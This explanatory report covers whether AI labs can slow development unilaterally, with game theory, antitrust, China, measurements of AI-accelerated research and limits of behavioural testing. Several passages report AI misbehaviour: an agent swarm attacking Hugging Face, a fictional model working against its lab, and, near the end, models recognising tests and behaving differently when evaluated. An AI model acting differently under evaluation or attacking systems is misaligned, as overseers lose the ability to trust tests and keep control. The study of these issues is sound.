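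Delays in learning that a rival has stopped undermine this. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival, not yet aware, keeps racing, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but others in which both firms stop can still exist.

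The outcome also depends on how much firms trust each other to be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is "crazy", meaning it will never stop whatever happens. If a firm thinks this is too likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two sane firms are very unlikely to race forever.

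Faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. In the paper's main numerical example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. If the unit of time is a year, the risk of disaster is about 63% for each year of racing. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is sane:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still manage to stop together on a known date.
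- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't. Each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than about seven months, it pays to stop first, because a sane rival will follow soon enough.

These thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real companies, but they do show that a little extra transparency isn't guaranteed to help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a simpler lesson in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. He concluded that slowing down will require tools for verification as well as companies sharing information about their AI development, much as nuclear arms control did. He also quoted the warning about transparency, which is compatible with his conclusion if verification is fast.

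With the profits in this example, a firm whose rival had already stopped would carry on unless the yearly risk of disaster was above about 39%, because the most it can lose is its future profits. Real executives presumably also care about staying alive, so they might stop at a lower risk. However, both firms in the model know exactly how dangerous the technology is. If one lab thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 1%, the second has no reason to stop when the first does. Labs would disagree like this in the situation Ceron Uribe describes as "anybody's guess".

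*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker answer by assuming that the winner gains a large advantage and any catastrophe falls on everyone. Under those assumptions, players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe, because a player that holds back gives up the prize and remains exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid this outcome because their rivals can be persuaded to stop. The theory therefore leaves open whether one lab can usefully stop alone, but it narrows the question to how the other labs would respond.

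### What the executives propose

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He said they could keep training models but should take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm this.

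He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

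His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting the evaluators but not to slowing down, which the essay's title asks the industry to do.

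Sam Altman agreed the same day, saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI would take evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a withheld model can still help build the next one.

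OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone a little further a few days earlier in an essay called *An Alien Mind*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in a commentary of the same title. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed. He also wrote that he believed "broader interventions are required". In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, these include international coordination to hold companies to formal safety standards. Pachocki thus accepts that a lab can stop alone but doubts that this would be enough.

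Pachocki also said that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research specifically, but has given priority to self-improvement and to AI that can do alignment research. A lab can therefore decide on its own which abilities to prioritize, although this choice gets less attention than speed. Mowshowitz would like models to be worse at improving themselves and better at mathematics or medicine, but thinks that competition pushes the labs the other way.

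*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement that Ceron Uribe signed, also blames "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Vanderpool, 2026). The statement appeals to government and does not ask any lab to slow down first. When Leo Gao of OpenAI signed, he compared self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His comparison may offer the best reason for that choice, since shutting down one reactor doesn't cool the others. But it also supports Irving, because an operator who thought his own reactor was about to run away would shut it down without consulting his competitors first.

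Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has described how a lab's leaders might persuade themselves not to stop. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in April 2025, researchers at a fictional American lab find signs that their best model is working against them while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the committee in charge votes to continue. The argument that persuades the committee is much like the one real officials have made in public, though a fictional scenario is not evidence of how real executives would act.

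### The case for stopping alone

Nothing physically prevents a lab from halting a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". That seems to conflict with the idea that competition leaves a lab no choice. By his account, Anthropic continues because of what it believes about the risks and benefits, and because it doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

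OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before the model's limited release, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. The release record shows no sign that the Astra pause did OpenAI serious harm. Google and Anthropic kept releasing models that summer, but the gap before Astra was ordinary for OpenAI.

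This is decent evidence that a lab can withstand a two-week delay, but not that it can withstand the year or two that Amodei wants. In that time, rivals releasing a top model every ten weeks or so would each release five to ten. Irving's claim is most convincing for pauses of weeks or perhaps a few months, and gets harder to defend for longer ones.

Amodei has a further reason for staying near the front, which he calls the Race to the Top. If Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and attracts good recruits because of it, other companies copy the practice to compete for staff. He says this works better for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote to the November essay, he concedes that the approach still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a lab can improve other labs'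 practices from second place, the benefit of being first has to be weighed against the acceleration it causes. Mowshowitz thinks the standards Anthropic is setting are far too low to justify that acceleration.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company has already survived several unilateral sacrifices. Their size would be useful to know, because they are the closest available evidence of how much a lab would lose by slowing down alone.

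### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and executives have good reason to worry about it. Before Amodei's essay, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described fears within the labs that working together would attract regulators' attention, and quoted a request from Anthropic for official guidance. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent one.

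Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the court decided that the agreement had no purpose beyond that restriction, a good safety argument would probably not make it legal. A promise by several labs to slow down together is therefore much legally riskier than a joint safety project in which each lab still sets its own timetable.

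On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order stopping the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman then said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence of statements as proof that the companies knew the risk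 and went ahead.

The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They may have trouble showing that anything slowed down, given how many models the defendants released that autumn. The case was still at an early stage in late October, when Koenig reported a dispute over whether SpaceXAI could separate itself from the other defendants (*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026).

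*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects officials' skeptical responses. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for big companies to keep small ones out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

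These assurances are narrower than they seem. The government's model for permissible cooperation is a 2014 policy on sharing technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. That question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a debate on it.

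Critics suspect that the companies want the exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would crush new companies that couldn't afford to comply. In June 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a related objection. He told reporters in Paris that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open. Like Amodei, Huang is not a neutral judge, since Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors and would lose money in a slowdown.

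Amodei says pacing should bind only the very best models. In a post saved by The Code/X Archive, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would not constrain companies that are catching up, and would hurt the frontier labs' business interests. If the rules took that form, they would be unusual for a cartel, because the members would hold themselves back while their challengers caught up.

Antitrust law doesn't stop one lab from slowing down by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company that delays its own model without consulting anyone hasn't made one. Fear of antitrust law is therefore a good reason for executives not to agree to a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why none of them has paused alone. The worry also doesn't apply in the same way to a law that requires every lab to slow down. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei calls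 regulation of all the American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

### Does China?

The fear of China is also mainly a reason against the American labs slowing down together. If Anthropic stopped for six months while OpenAI and Google carried on, the United States would still have two labs at the frontier, so China could overtake Anthropic without overtaking the United States. An executive who cites China to explain why his company can't pause therefore needs an extra argument. He could argue, for instance, that his company is so far ahead of the other American labs that the national lead depends on it, but no lab was that far ahead in late 2026.

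The fear is much better founded for a slowdown by all the American labs. Amodei wrote that pacing could give them the time they need without sacrificing the country's lead. But the extra year or two he hoped for is four to eight times the three-month gap Sebastian Raschka measured between the best public American models and the best open-weight Chinese one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was less worried, believing in September that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

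The three-month figure doesn't settle this, since it excludes unreleased models. Chinese developers may also depend partly on following the leaders, in which case they would slow down too if there were less to follow. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they depend on this. Even on Raschka's figure, it looks as if the leaders could delay a month or two without being overtaken, but a two-year delay would need either Chinese cooperation or some way of slowing Chinese labs at the same time. Amodei's plan includes both, since he wants talks with China and continued controls on exports to it.

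The first reactions were discouraging. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it matters how long each side takes to learn what the other is doing. A hotline could shorten that delay, but only if the two sides use it to report more than accidents.

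### What would decide between Irving and the executives?

The most useful evidence would be records of how the other labs reacted to OpenAI's summer pause. If managers at Anthropic or Google saw it as a chance to get ahead and brought forward a training run, the executives' fears are justified. If they barely noticed, or used the time for more tests of their own, Irving has the stronger argument. We can't learn this from release dates, because a model released in late July was probably close to finished before the pause began.

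It would also help to know how many customers OpenAI lost to rivals during the weeks of the pause, and how many came back once Astra was available. OpenAI must have some idea of both numbers. If most of them came back, a longer pause might be feasible, but if large customers signed multi-year contracts with a competitor, even a short delay could do permanent damage.

Whether a lab can slow down alone also depends on its private lead, which includes models it hasn't released. A lab that is six months ahead internally can stop for three months and still be first, so if it doesn't stop, its leaders are choosing not to. A lab that is two weeks ahead has little room to pause. Embedded evaluators working at several labs could in principle compare the labs' leads. But Armstrong and his co-authors' result suggests keeping the comparison from the labs, since a leader that learned how close its rivals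 were might cut its safety testing.

Finally, it matters how dangerous a lab's leaders privately believe their next model to be. If they put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at one in a thousand, they could reasonably decide that stopping alone isn't worth what the lab would lose. If they put it at one in ten, losing customers is a poor excuse for going ahead, and their only serious defence is that a rival would otherwise build something worse. They would then have to show that the rival's model would be more dangerous than their own, which would require knowing a good deal about both.

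## How close are the labs to AI that improves itself?

Amodei wanted a slower pace mainly because AI had started helping to build its successors. The disagreement is about how much this speeds up progress, and whether each gain in speed will lead to another at least as large.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Let *A* stand for a lab's research efficiency. When *A* doubles, the lab needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Suppose for now that AI does all the research, so that doubling *A* also doubles the amount of research the lab can do. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number *b* measures how fast this happens, with each doubling of *A* taking 2^*b* times as much research as the one before. Under these assumptions, *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A*^(1−*b*).

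With *b* = 0.5, a lab that has just doubled *A* can do research twice as fast, and the next doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes 8.5. With *b* = 1.5, the next doubling needs 2.83 times as much research, so it takes 17 months.

| Who does the research | *b* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 |
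| AI | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| AI | 1.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 |
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 |

In the first row, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Nothing physical can grow like that for long, but a lab might get several doublings in under a year before something stopped it. The last row has the same *b* as the first, but progress slows because the number of people doesn't grow when *A* does. Handing research from people to AI could therefore make slowing progress accelerate, even if the research got no easier.

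*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of this model, which derives from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 account of innovation. Cunningham and his colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. In the simple model, that happens whenever *b* is below 1.

One can estimate *b* from the past by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency have grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts *b* at 1, the dividing line. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect vary widely, including 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10-fold a year for the whole training process. If research effort tripled each year, those figures imply a *b* of about 1.2 and 0.5, so one can't tell from the historical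 record whether the loop would fade or speed up.

The assumption that AI does all the research is also false at present, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when models improve. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point.

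At that rate, doubling a lab's efficiency would increase its research effort only about 1.5 times, and it would have to double to reach the threshold. If nothing else grew, successive doublings of efficiency would take 12, 16 and 22 months. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the labs further from the threshold. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

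### Limits on computing power

The simple model's biggest omission is computing power. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training. If a lab doubled its number of AI researchers without adding chips, many of the new ones might have to wait their turn to use them. Nobody knows how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

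Some improvements also help only very large models. A lab needs a bigger training run to benefit from them, so without more chips, better algorithms could eventually stop helping. But a lab with a better model can earn or raise more money and buy more chips, though this loop is slower.

AI may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt. From outside, its first months could look just like the start of a runaway acceleration.

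They think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. Progress could then become very fast in those subjects and stay ordinary in others. Nearly all the measurements below use tasks of this kind, so they may not reflect progress in other subjects.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified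 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main measurement. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7 a few weeks earlier, when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. Anyone looking only at released models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump in the spring.

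METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary of the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

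The 80% figure is much weaker than the finding that progress had sped up. Anthropic could redact anything in the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts free use of the models.

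AI's share of the speedup matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold. By the time AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, it said its models had not reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now have. On METR's central estimates, progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly below the threshold. Either side could be right within METR's margin of error.

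Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't mean that Anthropic was making progress 12 times as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and AI speeds up only the coding by 12 times, the whole project finishes about 1.8 times as fast.

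People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer on their tasks. In a follow-up with later tools, reported in February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time for programmers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI had tended to drop out of the experiment. Even so, the measured effects are far smaller than a factor of 12.

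METR warned that the index of Anthropic's acceleration covers tasks with results that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real research. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the visit and had little confidence in its answer.

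### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the internal model that began producing major mathematical results had about 0.76.

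If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Much of what is left to predict is presumably hard, so a model may need to understand a program quite well to raise that probability by a few more percentage points.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training data, would have suggested that the decline would slow.

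The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow years before it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that period, mainly because the company learned to train them to reason after pretraining. In 2026 pretraining began contributing a lot again after contributing little for a while, which doesn't mean the models improved seven times faster overall. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubts but thinks possible.

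OpenAI explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. It mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and AI only "in a smaller part", though it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Both explanations could be true, since the companies may have invested differently, and METR measured finished models while OpenAI measured only pretraining. But OpenAI's account shows that a steep curve alone is not evidence of self-improvement.

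AI capabilities can accelerate for reasons other than self-improvement. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new way of training and using AI. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows a lab to enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible, in which case a lab watching for acceleration could miss the change.

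Even so, OpenAI's use of AI in research is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started very small, so the statement is better evidence of a change in working habits than of a hundredfold change in results. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

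Pachocki worries that AI could soon advance pretraining research as suddenly as it advanced mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a better model began solving important ones. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. But he argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that a model could find those without many chips.

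### Can the models do research without people?

Both labs still describe AI mainly as an assistant. To improve itself, it would also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, which takes up much of a human researcher's time. METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% improvement had taken people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

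In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the ability to pick good experiments separately from the ability to write code. They made eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. The AI under test proposed experiments in words. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each run had five days in total and 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

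The researchers gave 24 human experts the same tasks, coding assistant and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best attempt. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, although the confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

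Before December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three, so recent models reach good answers much sooner. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, they found no acceleration. Those scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

That is still useful to a lab, because halving the chip time each experiment needs lets it run twice as many on the same chips. It is less clear whether it would help with a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no entirely new component in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required much invention, or may have been too short to allow it.

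The tasks were also tidier than most research because each came with a reliable score, which labs often lack. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and discarded any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked for this variation.

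In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks its own staff do. None met the standard it expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to judge its own research.

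The same test is a reason to be cautious about METR's figure for Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. If models with similar index scores can differ that much on the test, a rise in a similar index doesn't reliably show how much better Anthropic's models have become at research. But Epoch's work is mostly analysis and writing for readers, and a lab could automate a lot of its engineering with a model that is poor at both.

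In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that labs should build on this division of labour by aiming for AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They expect this to be safer and faster. The speed claim is plausible while models and people make different mistakes, as they did in TasteVal. It becomes harder to defend once the models are better at every step, because people would then slow the work down. The safety argument would still hold, but a lab in a race would be tempted to remove people anyway.

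### Can the labs foresee the speed?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research differ by years. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Thomas Kwa used a simple model, described in METR's *Notes* in February, to forecast 99% automation in about 2032. His forecast came out before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so he might give an earlier date now.

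Part of the disagreement is about whether something other than research skill, such as the supply of chips, will limit progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, which produced *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model in which getting better at choosing experiments can be enough to cause runaway acceleration, even with a fixed supply of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the model, the probability of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on eight small, tidy tasks carries over to research at a frontier lab.

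Ege Erdil of the AI start-up Mechanize and other researchers have argued that a lack of good data could hold models back. If he is right, a lab with excellent algorithms and AI systems that do research without tiring would still have to wait for data that teaches its models new skills. The disagreement between the two camps therefore depends partly on whether AI can produce that data itself. AI can already help design practice problems with answers a computer can check, which supports Kokotajlo's view for coding and mathematics. Erdil's argument is much stronger for work that can be learned only through experience in the world.

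Recent attempts to predict the speed have gone badly. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By October, METR thought that AI was already speeding up research in this way.

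The labs have some foresight. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would score, and OpenAI can extend its loss curve a little way with reasonable confidence. But OpenAI can't tell from a loss figure what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.7, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

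Predicting further ahead is harder because small differences in the loop take a long time to show. Suppose again that AI does all the research and that *A* has just doubled in 12 months. If *b* is 0.9, the next doubling takes about 11.2 months, and if *b* is 1.1, it takes about 12.9. No lab could reliably tell these apart with measurements as uncertain as METR's. Yet progress keeps speeding up in the first case until something outside the loop stops it, and gradually slows in the second.

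Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The labs presumably have most of these figures, so they know more than the public does. They can probably predict the pace of their next model or two, but on present evidence they can't predict whether the acceleration will continue after that. Anthropic and OpenAI are nonetheless both handing more of their research to AI.

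## What can the labs not see in the models they build?

A lab has a complete copy of its own model and can record every calculation the model makes. But nobody can yet work out from those billions of numbers what the model will do when, for example, it finds somebody else's password while tidying a customer's files. Pretraining loss doesn't help much in predicting such behavior. Labs therefore rely on indirect methods. They test the model, attack it, read the reasoning it writes, study its internal computations and watch it at work. If Ceron Uribe meant "blindfolded" as a claim about how well labs can inspect their models, its truth depends on how much these methods miss.

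### Behavioural tests

The simplest method is to give a model a fixed set of tasks and count the failures. Because the tasks stay the same, a lab can compare one model with the next and notice if something has got worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as one of the company's three approaches, along with monitoring and adversarial auditing.

Testing can't prove that a model never fails, even if it passes every test. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. Its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 tests, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So a lab that has seen no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. In a product with ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day.

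The true rate could be much lower, but to bring the limit down to ten failures a day, the lab would need about three million tests without a failure. A model that fails once in every 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, after which it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

This calculation assumes that the model treats a test like ordinary use, which is less and less true. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. Stronger models more easily notice invented data, simulated tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction.

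In a study that OpenAI published on 3 November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of the real cases. The usual fear is the opposite, that a model will behave well while it thinks someone is grading it and worse afterwards.

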